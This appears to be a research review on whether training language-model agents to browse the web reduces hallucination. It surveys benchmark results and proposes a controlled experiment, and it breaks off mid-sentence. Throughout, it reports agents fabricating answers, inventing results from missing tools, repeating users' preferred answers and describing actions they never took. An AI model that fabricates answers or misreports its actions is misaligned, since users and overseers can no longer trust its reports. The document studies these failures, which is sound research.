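*Go-Browse* (Gandhi and Neubig, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to navigate the websites in WebArena, a benchmark with working copies of sites such as an online shop and a discussion forum. The agent can tell the user that a task is infeasible, but it probably saw very few examples of when to do so. *Go-Browse* discarded 403 proposed tasks because a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had failed to complete them in up to three attempts. It then trained the agent to imitate 9,504 successful sessions and left out 17,245 failed ones. The agent's success rate on WebArena rose from 8.3% to 21.7%, but this does not show whether it became more or less likely to claim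 success falsely on the tasks it failed.

The Allen Institute for AI trained and tested its navigation models in a similar way. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning on more than 100,000 generated sessions and over 30,000 human demonstrations. They filtered most of the generated sessions, keeping only those that a judge model considered successful. People recording demonstrations could note that a step was impossible, but reviewers checked that each session completed its task, and any that failed had to be corrected or recorded again. One of the four evaluation benchmarks was a version of WebVoyager without the infeasible tasks, and the larger of the two models completed 78.2% of the remaining ones.

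Gupta and colleagues describe a fault that could lead to false claims about actions. Before each action, the model writes a short thought explaining what it is about to do, but the thought does not always match the action. For example, the thought may mention typing text and pressing Enter when the model only presses Enter. The model sees its earlier thoughts at later steps and sometimes uses them as memory, so it could report an action that never happened. The researchers do not say how often this occurs.

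*WebGym* comes closest to testing for fabrication, because its reward depends partly on a check for invented answers. After each session, GPT-4o looks in the screenshots for every fact the task requires. It then compares the agent's final answer with the screenshots and fails the session if any claim does not appear there. The instructions for this second check include a warning that the agent is quite likely to have made something up.

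One of the published sessions shows why such checks are necessary. The task was to find out which foods the Whole30 diet eliminates and the programme's reasons for eliminating each group. The agent listed the foods correctly but gave only general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. A judge given just the task description accepted the answer as supported by the screenshots. A judge that checked each requirement separately found no specific reasons in the screenshots and rejected the answer, as did a human assessor.

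This reward gives an agent no credit for inventing an answer. Like the usual outcome reward in search training, it also gives no credit for admitting failure. The model is trained only on successful sessions, so training makes supported answers more likely but doesn't directly penalize fabricated ones.

The training raised the agent's success rate to 43%. Success required an answer that matched the screenshots, so to the extent that the judge was reliable, the trained agent must have given supported answers more often. In the other 57% of test tasks, it could have invented an answer, admitted failure or run out of steps. *WebGym* reports only success rates, not how often each of these happened. The judge's separate verdicts on the final answers could have been used to calculate a fabrication rate before and after training.

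The published success rates for these three agents therefore don't show whether navigation training makes a model fabricate more or less. The training might increase fabrication because it leaves out nearly all the cases in which a model should admit failure, but imitating sessions that end in supported answers could also teach a model to rely on what is on the screen.

### Errors that spread through a research session

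A long session gives a model more opportunities to treat its own mistake as a fact. The agent in *WebGym* keeps written notes so that it need not review every earlier screenshot. It can add to these notes but has instructions not to change earlier entries, so a price it misreads early on can end up in the final answer. The notes are still useful. In one comparison, the trained agent succeeded on 34.5% of tasks with them and 31.5% without.

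Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, examined whole sessions from six research agents, five of them commercial products. Their benchmark, DeepHalluBench, has 100 tasks. Of these, 75 are the tasks from existing collections on which two open-source agents hallucinated most. The researchers made the other 25 by changing a detail, such as a date, in answerable questions so that no answer met all the conditions. Half of the tasks call for a report and half for a short answer. Because the researchers chose difficult tasks, the error rates are higher than users would normally encounter.

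The researchers reconstructed each session from what the product displayed and divided it into individual actions and claims. An automated checker compared the claims with the pages the agent had retrieved. A claim counted as fabricated if none of those pages supported it, and as misattributed if the cited page did not support it but another retrieved page did. The checker correctly judged 95% of the claims in one standard fact-checking collection and 87% in another. Some claims counted as fabricated may have come from pages that the agent read but the product did not display.

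The table shows the share of claims with each fault, and the results for the 25 short-answer questions that had an answer and the 25 that did not. Zhan and colleagues ran each question twice and counted it as correct if either run was correct. The estimates in the fifth column are calculated from the published share of all 50 questions that each agent declined. They are approximate because the published figures may not treat the two runs in the same way.

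| Agent | Claims fabricated | Claims misattributed | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined (estimate) | Unanswerable: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 12% | 28% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 28% | 16% | 28% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 0% | 48% | 72% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | 24% | 12% | 8% |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 0% | 80% | 80% |

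Each of the six agents made claims that none of its retrieved pages supported, at rates between about 10% and 15%. With misattributed claims included, the total was 22% or 23% for four of them.

The agents differed far more on the unanswerable questions. Gemini answered all of them, and Grok answered all but two. Salesforce's agent declined 80% of them, but it also declined about 80% of the answerable ones, so it seems to have given up on hard questions in general. Zhan and colleagues describe OpenAI's and Perplexity's agents as the only ones to strike some balance, but by the estimate in the table, Perplexity declined answerable questions more often than unanswerable ones. Only OpenAI and Qwen declined unanswerable questions more often than answerable ones, by 12 and 24 percentage points (three and six questions). Being able to search evidently does not enable an agent to tell an impossible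 question from a difficult one.

Zhan and colleagues then traced how errors spread. They linked two errors if the earlier one implied the later one, or if the agent planned a step based on an earlier false claim. For Gemini and OpenAI, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the session. Salesforce's agent had fewer such errors early on, and over 40% of its errors came in the last third.

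Early errors would tend to dominate such a count even if they were no more harmful than late ones, because they have more of the session left in which to spread. A link between two errors also does not prove that one caused the other, since an agent might make the same mistake twice independently. Only 0.2% to 1.8% of actions rested on earlier hallucinations in each of the five agents whose planning the researchers could see. Errors therefore seem to spread mostly as false claims repeated in later notes and in the report, and much less by misdirecting searches.

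The way agents read may make early mistakes harder to correct, because they can easily miss a correction that appears late and on a single page. They used fewer of the passages they retrieved later in a session, even when those passages were more relevant to the question. They also tended to overlook information that appeared in only a few passages. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 84% of the small groups of similar passages and 74% of the large ones.

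But an agent can also fabricate an answer without having made an earlier error. Zhan and colleagues identified some short-answer sessions in which the agent had made no hallucinated claims before answering but had failed to find the answer. In these cases Salesforce's agent declined to answer, while the commercial agents often made up an answer.

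## The case that general capability explains the gains

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in much more than its browsing training. It tends to know more, reason better and follow instructions more reliably. A sceptic can therefore explain a fall in hallucination without giving browsing training any special role:

1. Newer models browse better than older ones, and they also know more.
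2. A model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill with fabrications.
3. Hallucination would therefore fall from one generation to the next even if browsing practice had no effect on it.
4. So the fact that better browsers fabricate less does not show that browsing training is the cause.

Fan and colleagues support the second step, concluding from their HalluHard results that more capable models tend to hallucinate less. They do not apply that conclusion to browsing training.

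The second step leaves out guessing. Let *A* be the share of questions that a model answers correctly, and *H* the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, which is the hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis uses. The share of all questions that it answers wrongly is then

(1 − *A*) × *H*.

Suppose a model answers half of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 80% of the rest. It gives 40 wrong answers per 100 questions. If its successor answers 70% correctly and still guesses wrongly on 80% of the rest, it gives 24. Users see fewer fabrications, but the new model is no more likely to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. In other cases, greater knowledge can fail to reduce fabrications because the proportion of wrong guesses among the remaining questions rises enough to cancel the gain.

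Capability raises *A* almost by definition. Whether it also lowers *H* is much less clear.

### Hallucination by size and generation

The best evidence that general capability explains the gains comes from HalluHard results with the browser off. The table gives hallucination rates as percentages for three sizes of GPT-5, its successor GPT-5.2 and three sizes of Claude 4.5.

| Model | Average | Programming | Legal | Medical | Research |
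|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 71.0 | 77.3 | 95.3 | 96.9 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9 | 54.7 | 63.5 | 92.7 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 50.3 | 52.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 64.8 | 41.2 | 46.9 | 83.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 36.8 | 46.4 | 72.7 | 79.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6 | 37.2 | 51.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
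| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 |

The average falls by 31 points from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.2 Thinking. Of those points, 13 come from the larger model, 7 from reasoning before answering, and 11 from the newer generation.

Of these, the effect of size is the most useful for the capability argument. OpenAI trained the GPT-5 models to browse, so comparing their sizes comes close to varying capability while keeping the browsing training the same. A small model may learn less from that training, but with the browser off, a larger model's capacity to store more knowledge is a simpler explanation for the difference. Claude 4.5 shows a similar pattern, with a drop of almost 20 points from Haiku to Opus.

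Reasoning also makes a model more capable without additional browsing training, but its effect on hallucination is less consistent. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5 stayed between 44% and 47% at every setting. DeepSeek's reasoning model averaged 76.8% over all four fields, compared with 75.8% for its non-reasoning counterpart. Fan and colleagues point out that models tend to write longer answers with more references when they reason more, which gives them more chances to make a mistake.

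A larger model and a newer generation also helped in different fields. Going from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5 lowered the hallucination rate by 24.5 points on legal questions and 20.7 on programming, but by only 2.5 on medical questions. Going from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 lowered the medical rate by 20.1 points and the legal rate by only 6.4. If the newer generation had improved only in the way a larger model does, its gains should have followed the same pattern. OpenAI probably also changed something else, such as the training data or the rewards for factual answers. Browsing training is another possible cause, but these results don't show which one was responsible.

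Capability also predicts hallucination less well across models from different companies. Kimi K2 Thinking, with about a trillion parameters, averaged 80.1%, worse than GPT-5-mini. HalluHard requires long, detailed answers with citations, which favours models that know a lot. Fan and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ravichander and colleagues in which larger models generally hallucinated less when the task required an answer, but not necessarily when the right response was to refuse.

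### How closely a test follows capability

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues developed a way to check whether a safety test measures anything besides capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of language understanding, knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. After putting the benchmarks on a common scale, they found the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models, called the first principal component. This combination captured 70.8% of the variation in the scores, and they used each model's value on it as its capability score.

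Ren and colleagues then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety test, using the Spearman correlation. It is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. They treated values below 0.4 as low. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another.

Scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions on which WebGPT beat GPT-3, had a correlation of 0.81 with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher TruthfulQA score and present it as progress on honesty, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Their study used a multiple-choice version of the test, so it is unsurprising that the scores rose with ordinary accuracy.

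Their results for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its actual success rate, depend heavily on the measure. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. The correlation was just 0.20 for the root mean square calibration error, which compares confidence only with the success rate at that level of confidence.

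The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and whether it was right, depends on accuracy as well as calibration. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time and always 95% confident scores about 0.05, while one that is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident scores 0.24. Lower is better, so the second model does much worse because it is right less often, even though both are perfectly calibrated.

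Like the Brier score, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly depends directly on how much the model knows. The rate *H*, another measure of hallucination, depends more on what the model does when it lacks the answer. Even if capability explains most of the variation in the share of wrong answers, it may not explain the variation in *H*.

Scores on some honesty tests fell as capability rose. More capable chat models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer (a correlation of −0.67 between capability and resisting this), and they did slightly worse on the ambiguous questions in BBQ (−0.37), where the correct answer is "unknown". The models in this study, such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, are from 2024 or earlier, so the exact correlations may differ for newer models.

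### Controlling for capability

A researcher who wants to know whether browsing skill predicts hallucination beyond what capability predicts can calculate a partial correlation. This takes the part of each model's hallucination rate that its capability does not predict, and the part of its browsing skill that its capability does not predict, and correlates the two. Writing H for hallucination, B for browsing skill, C for capability and *r* for an ordinary correlation, the formula is

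*r*(H,B given C) = [*r*(H,B) − *r*(H,C) × *r*(B,C)] / √[(1 − *r*(H,C)²) × (1 − *r*(B,C)²)].

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hallucination correlates at −0.6 with browsing skill and −0.7 with capability, and that browsing skill and capability correlate at 0.8. For the partial correlation between browsing skill and hallucination, holding capability constant, the numerator is −0.6 + 0.56 = −0.04 and the denominator is √(0.51 × 0.36), or about 0.43. The result is about −0.09, so the link between browsing skill and hallucination almost disappears among models of equal capability. With browsing skill held constant instead, the correlation between capability and hallucination is still −0.46.

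This result is fragile, although it favours the sceptic. If the first correlation were −0.7 instead of −0.6, the partial correlation would be −0.33 rather than −0.09. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval around −0.09 would run from about −0.53 to 0.38, which includes both a strong protective effect and a harmful one. Even that interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the models were independent, and models from the same company share data and training methods.

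A more basic problem with the calculation is that browsing training may itself raise capability, since practice at breaking questions into parts, comparing sources and keeping track of a long task could help with other work. If it does, controlling for capability removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

The invented correlations alone cannot show whether general capability improves browsing skill or browsing skill improves general capability. If capability improves browsing, an increase of one standard deviation in browsing skill lowers hallucination by only 0.11 standard deviations. If browsing improves capability, the same increase lowers hallucination by 0.60 standard deviations, 0.11 directly and 0.49 through the added capability. Both figures assume linear relationships and no other common causes.

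Most models probably develop much of their general capability before any browsing training, because they have acquired most of their knowledge by then. But browsing training may also affect general capability. When Yin and colleagues trained a small model to call tools, it improved on a separate tool-use test but got slightly worse at following instructions, so this kind of training can raise some parts of a capability score and lower others.

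The choice of capability score can also distort the result. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the company's Intelligence Index, and avoiding hallucination on it makes up another 5%. Using this index as the control would therefore partly control for hallucination itself. A score built from tests that involve neither browsing nor abstention would avoid this problem, and most of the benchmarks used by Ren and colleagues are of this kind. Browsing skill is just as hard to measure separately, because some models can answer many BrowseComp questions from memory.

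### Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, is a clear counterexample to the idea that capability by itself makes models more cautious and so less likely to hallucinate. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it first on the Intelligence Index and on the AA-Omniscience index, where it scored 40, seven points more than the previous leader. It had the highest accuracy of any model tested, but *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter *The Batch*, reported that it ranked only 15th on avoiding hallucination. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gives its hallucination rate at launch as 55%.

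Safety filters complicate the result slightly because they send some sensitive questions from Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions in this test. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the same pattern in Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5 without these filters.

Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on four sets of factual questions without search or other tools. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was well above Opus 4.8's on all four, but Opus 4.8 gave fewer wrong answers on three. Anthropic explains that Opus 4.8 had improved on earlier models mainly by abstaining when uncertain, while Mythos 5 improved by answering more questions correctly.

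Anthropic's comparison counts wrong answers among all questions. This also answers a possible objection to the hallucination rate, which is that a model that knows more fails only on harder questions, so its rate covers a different set of questions from a weaker model's. Mythos 5 had fewer gaps in its knowledge than Opus 4.8 but fabricated more answers on three of the four tests, because it guessed more often.

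The same readiness to answer appeared when information or tools were missing. Anthropic tested this with 500 requests that called for a tool the model did not have, such as a way to run code, and 500 that referred to something that was not there, such as an attachment the user had not included. The table gives the share of prompts on which each model avoided inventing a result.

| Model | Unavailable tool | Missing reference |
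|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 87% | 82% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 95% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89% | 92% |

Anthropic links these failures to the factual results, noting that Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. But when Anthropic asked the model for the exact command to run a program that was not in its training data, and gave it no way to look the command up, it always said it did not know.

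Mythos 5 also set records on long tasks that require tools, so its results are no better evidence that practice as an agent makes a model cautious than that capability does.

Later models followed a similar pattern. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Fable 5 with its successor, Fable 5.1, which scored four points higher on the Intelligence Index. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. By the formula above, wrong answers rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 per 100 questions. (Fable 5's hallucination rate was lower at launch, so differences between the launch and September figures may reflect changes in the testing.) The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports a similar trade-off for Opus 5, which scored seven points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to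 50%.

### Knowledge and caution in other models

Greater capability can also leave the hallucination rate unchanged. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro knew more facts than Gemini 2.5 Pro but had the same hallucination rate, 88%. The rate then fell to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The 11% figure comes from the newer version of AA-Omniscience, which removed easy questions, but this should have little effect on a rate calculated only from the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Capability does not easily explain why the rate stayed the same for one generation and then fell so much over the next two. A change in how Google trains its models to handle uncertainty is a more likely explanation.

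The October rankings show that a model can have more knowledge than another and be much less cautious about answering. Fable 5.1 answered the most questions correctly, but its net score of 46 from Artificial Analysis implies that it answered about 22% wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon answered fewer questions correctly but less than 5% wrongly. Command A+, which is not among the top three for accuracy, had the third-lowest hallucination rate, 14%.

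The apparent effect of capability on hallucination can reverse with the choice of test. Jackson and colleagues found in November 2025 that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience, below 30%, compared with 48% for the larger Sonnet 4.5. But on HalluHard, Haiku had the highest rate of the three Claude 4.5 models. A model with little knowledge can do well on AA-Omniscience by declining to answer, but it can seldom write the detailed, sourced answers that HalluHard requires without making something up.

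The same distinction appears in open models. Artificial Analysis has found that their accuracy on AA-Omniscience is strongly related to their size, but Jackson and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2 on the overall index because it guessed less.

### Training for factuality without browsing

Experiments on a single model give stronger evidence than comparisons between products, because researchers can change how the model handles uncertainty without changing most of its other abilities. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* with two small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B.

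The method uses web pages, but the model never sees them. The researchers took real user requests that called for factual answers and collected up to ten web pages for each. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote an answer without any tools. A program then picked out the relevant passages from the pages, and a larger model checked whether they contradicted the answer. The answer received a reward of 1 if the larger model found no contradictions and 0 if it found any. Admitting uncertainty therefore received the same reward as a correct answer, whereas the usual outcome reward would give it nothing.

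A model could earn this reward every time by saying almost nothing. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues also penalised the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. When they made this penalty too weak, the model did write very short, uninformative answers.

The models were tested without web access on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B when it could answer "I don't know". The last column, and the shares of correct answers and abstentions before training, are calculated from the published rates.

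| Test | Training | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, of those not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 8% | 71% | 89% |
| PopQA | After | 18% | 55% | 27% | 33% |
| GPQA | Before | 49% | 1% | 50% | 98% |
| GPQA | After | 44% | 28% | 28% | 51% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the PopQA result as 44.4% fewer incorrect answers, but the figure is in percentage points. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, a relative reduction of 62%.

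Training did not reduce the model's knowledge. When prompted to give its best guess to every question, the model had an accuracy of 20.2% on PopQA before training and 20.6% after, and its accuracy on GPQA went from 48.2% to 48.8%. Its average over ten tests of instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding rose from 61.6 to 62.2. The researchers had planned to stop training if any of these scores fell by more than 10%, so the method partly selects for models that keep their skills. But general capability hardly changed, so it cannot explain the fall in wrong answers.

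Changing the reward reduced wrong answers on PopQA more than doubling the model's size did. Before training, Qwen3-4B answered 82.2% of the questions wrongly, 11 points more than the 8B model. Changing the reward lowered the error rate by 36 points in the 4B model and 44 points in the 8B model. After training, the 4B model was wrong on 46.6% of the questions, far fewer than the 8B model before training, although it was still less capable overall.

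The model also made fewer factual claims in its biographies, an average of 13.6 instead of 30.0, but almost as many correct ones (8.6, down from 8.8). By contrast, when Chen and colleagues rewarded answers for general quality, as rated by another model, the share of false claims in biographies rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. A model that rates answers without checking their facts can give higher ratings to longer, more detailed ones.

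These results weaken both the browsing explanation and the capability explanation. If a company added a reward like this while training a model to browse, as OpenAI may have done with GPT-5, the model would fabricate less even with the browser off, and an outsider might credit the browsing training.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* describes a training method that does not use web pages, even to calculate the reward. The method teaches a 4-billion-parameter model to estimate its chance of being correct and to abstain if that chance is below a threshold set by the user. The model trained on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. On a set of hard competition problems, abstaining improved its ratio of correct to fabricated answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5, a much more capable model. The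 improvement also carried over to factual questions in other fields.

Yin and colleagues also trained a small model on mathematics, with an ordinary reward for correct answers, and it became more likely to make up tools that don't exist. The two studies used different models and tests, but together they suggest that a reward can teach a model to guess or to admit doubt, and that the model then does the same on unrelated tasks, whether or not it has ever browsed the web.

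## Experiments that could separate the explanations

Chen and colleagues made a model guess less by changing its reward, without letting it browse. Researchers could test browsing training similarly, with copies of one model that differ only in what they practise and how their answers are scored. Several studies have run parts of this experiment, though most counted only correct answers.

### Four kinds of practice and two rewards

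The experiment begins with a short round of supervised fine-tuning of one small open model on search sessions, worked mathematics problems and refusals. Every copy starts from the resulting weights. *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Agentic Search by Recycling Zero-Variance Queries During Training* (Coelho, Magalhães and colleagues, 2026) used a shared start of this kind to compare training methods. Its models first imitated about 6,300 successful search sessions, and every reinforcement learning run began from there.

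Giving every copy the same brief browsing training at the start solves two practical problems. Every copy can then operate the browser when tested with it, which GPT-3 could not do in the WebGPT comparison. The initial training also makes it safer to reward abstaining, because Zhang and colleagues' model refused nearly every question if it received such a reward before it had learned to search. But even the copies that go on to practise mathematics have had a little browsing training, so the experiment measures only what reinforcement learning adds.

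Each copy then practises one of four kinds of task:

1. Browsing: factual questions, with a search tool that returns relevant pages.
2. Mathematics or code: problems with checkable answers and no browser.
3. Irrelevant pages: the same factual questions, with a search tool that returns pages about something else.
4. No browser: the same factual questions, answered from memory.

The browsing and no-browser copies practise the same questions, so a difference between them shows what the browser adds to training. The irrelevant-pages copies also write queries and read long texts, but the texts don't help them. If their behaviour changes as much as the browsing copies' does, useful pages are not the cause. Comparing the no-browser copies with the maths copies shows the effect of practising factual questions.

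In each group, half of the copies receive the usual outcome reward for correct answers only. The other half also receive partial credit, such as 0.2 points, for abstaining. With four kinds of practice, this makes eight training conditions.

The credit has to suit the difficulty of the tasks. With a credit of 0.2, abstaining scores better on average than answering only when the chance of being right is below 20%. If a copy could solve 60% of its maths problems but only 15% of its factual questions, the credit would hardly affect the maths training. The researchers should choose maths problems and factual questions with similar success rates.

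### Making the training comparable

Equal compute could mean equal numbers of attempts, of generated words or of updates to the weights, and these can differ widely. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for search, a model learns nothing from a question if all its attempts receive the same score. Coelho and colleagues give the probability of this for *K* attempts that each succeed with probability *p*:

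*p*<sup>*K*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

With four attempts per question, a copy that succeeds half the time learns nothing from one question in eight. A copy that succeeds 10% of the time, as it might with irrelevant pages, learns nothing from two thirds of them. Two copies could therefore make the same number of attempts but learn from very different numbers of questions. Coelho and colleagues reduced this waste by returning the uninformative questions to the pool, because a question that is too hard early in training may become useful later. By the end of training, roughly three quarters of the useful questions were recycled.

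Credit for abstaining also changes how much a copy can learn. If a copy answers a question wrongly three times and abstains once, all four attempts score 0 under the correctness-only reward, so the copy learns nothing from them. With the credit, the abstention scores higher than the wrong answers, and training makes abstaining more likely. The researchers should report results both for equal numbers of attempts and for equal numbers of questions whose attempts received different scores.

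The question set should include both questions the starting model can answer from memory and questions it cannot. If it excluded questions the model can answer without tools, as *Rufus-Air* does, the no-browser copies would have almost nothing they could get right.

The researchers must also check that the browsing copies can find the answers. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, examined the 2018 copy of Wikipedia that many search-training studies use. Of their 9,000 training questions, 3,321 depended on pages missing from it. A model trained with an ordinary outcome reward still answered 1,697 of those correctly at least once, and it got 831 right on every attempt. On the other 866, almost 10% of the training set, it had both successes and failures to learn from. Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on these questions largely rewarded lucky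 guesses from memory.

This was an accidental version of the irrelevant-pages condition, mixed into ordinary browsing training. It lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points compared with training on a corpus that included the missing pages. When Zhao and colleagues removed the affected questions, the two corpora gave nearly the same results, so the missing pages caused the drop. They did not report whether the lucky guesses also made the models guess more often when they lacked an answer, which the irrelevant-pages copies would show.

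Their results also support using a simple reward and a fixed format. The outcome reward matched or beat three schemes that were more elaborate in three of five settings. Changing only the format in which Qwen3-8B wrote its tool calls lowered its average accuracy from 49.5% to 42.4%, a larger difference than many studies report between training methods.

### Simulated and replayed search

The live web is poorly suited to controlled experiments because its pages change between runs. Researchers can replace it with a language model that writes the search results. In *ZeroSearch*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to produce either useful or noisy documents, depending on a few words in its prompt. They then trained other models with this simulator, making the documents noisier as training went on. A 3-billion-parameter model trained with the best simulator answered 34.5% of the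 test questions correctly, compared with 32.8% when trained with Google. Even when half of the documents were noisy throughout training, the model reached 32.6%, up from 8.8% before training.

The switch between useful and noisy documents could almost supply the irrelevant-pages condition. But Sun and colleagues also put the correct answer in the simulator's prompt so that it could write about subjects outside its knowledge. A document meant to be noisy could therefore contain the answer. Researchers running the new experiment should leave the answer out of the prompt for irrelevant pages and discard any document that still contains it.

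Replaying stored search results gives tighter control. In *MTA-Agent*, Peng, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about pictures using tool results they had saved while writing the questions. Each tool call returned the result of the most similar stored call. A model with 8 billion parameters scored 36.6% before training, 46.3% after training with replayed results and 48.7% after training with live tools. Replay therefore produced about four fifths of the gain from training with live tools.

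With such a store, every browsing copy would get the same result for the same query. To create irrelevant pages, the program could return the result stored for an unrelated query, so the copies in both conditions would read real pages of similar length and style. However, Peng and colleagues' program returned a tool error if no stored call was similar enough, which gives a model practice with a failing tool. If one group encountered more errors than another, it could do better on the broken-browser test for that reason alone.

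A further control could train copies of the model to write their own search results, as Fan and colleagues did in *SSRL*. These copies would practise the steps of searching without receiving any outside information. If they became as cautious as the browsing copies, the habit of writing queries and checking results would be a more likely cause of the caution than reading pages. They might instead become less cautious, since the training rewards them for inventing documents that lead to the right answer.

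### Testing with the browser on, off and broken

The researchers would test the starting model and every copy with the browser on and off, counting right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. They would then break the browser in two ways.

The first is an open failure, such as an error message, which OpenAI used in its GPT-5 tests. The second is a silent failure, in which the pages look normal but contain a false answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that could be reused to create silent failures. A language model rewrote the search results for 418 factual questions to include a false answer that was plausible, unrelated to the question or made up. For a question about the German chancellor, the plausible answer was the former chancellor Olaf Scholz and the unrelated one was "11".

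When the results contained a false answer, the 14 models gave that answer an average of 68.0% of the time if it was plausible, 36.9% if it was made up and 12.6% if it was unrelated. On questions that a model had answered correctly without tools, it switched to the plausible false answer 56.4% of the time. For example, every model correctly named the dog Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but after reading altered pages, several named the monkey Albert II.

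This test could reveal a drawback of browsing training. If the pages in training are always reliable, the browsing copies may learn to rely on every page they retrieve, while the irrelevant-pages copies learn not to. Training might then make the browsing copies better with a working browser but worse with a silently broken one. Evidence-blocked search would add a milder case, where the pages lack the answer but contain nothing deliberately false.

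The last set of questions is about invented people, such as where a made-up footballer was born. These questions have no correct answer, so any answer a copy gives is a fabrication, and differences in knowledge cannot explain the results. The researchers would have to check that the names belong to no real person, especially for tests with the browser on. They should also include obscure real people, because a copy that refused every question would get a perfect score on the invented ones, and because the models in HalluHard fabricated more often about obscure real items than about invented ones.

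### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts if none of the others applies. "Errors" means wrong answers as a share of all questions.

| Explanation | Browser on | Browser off | Browser broken | Invented people, browser off | Credit for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages alone | All copies make far fewer errors | No kind of practice helps | Errors return to at least the browser-off level | No kind of practice helps | Little effect |
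| Learned restraint | Browsing copies abstain when the pages lack an answer | Browsing copies make fewer errors than maths or no-browser copies of equal accuracy | Browsing copies abstain most | Browsing copies abstain most | Browsing copies become cautious even without it |
| Reward design | Copies trained with credit make fewer errors | Copies trained with credit make fewer errors | Copies trained with credit abstain more | Copies trained with credit abstain more | Large effect after every kind of practice |
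| General capability | Errors fall as capability rises | Copies of equal capability make equally many errors | Copies of equal capability do equally well | Copies of equal capability do equally well | Little effect at equal capability |

Several of the explanations are probably partly true, and the design can measure how they combine. The most informative combination is browsing practice with credit for abstaining. A copy trained this way could learn to abstain only after a failed search, as in the earlier worked example. It would then do well with the browser on but still guess with the browser off. A copy trained with the same credit but no browser has to learn when its own memory is unreliable. If it made far fewer errors than the browsing copy when both were tested with the browser off, that would be strong evidence that caution learned from pages does not carry over to memory.

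Existing studies fill in only parts of the table. Zhang and colleagues varied the reward for search agents and found a large effect with the browser on, but they did not test with it off or include a maths group. Sun and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, one without search, one with Google and one with simulated search. The copies answered 27.2%, 39.5% and 40.9% of questions correctly, respectively. But they tested the first copy without search and the other two with it, so the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the browser.

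### The key comparison, with invented numbers

The browser-off claim depends mainly on how the copies trained on browsing and on maths change from the starting model. Suppose the copies trained with credit for abstaining give these results with the browser off.

| Copy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Browsing | 25% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics | 25% | 40% | 35% |
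| No browser | 25% | 36% | 39% |

Wrong answers fell by 15 points after browsing practice and by 10 points after maths practice. The difference between the changes is

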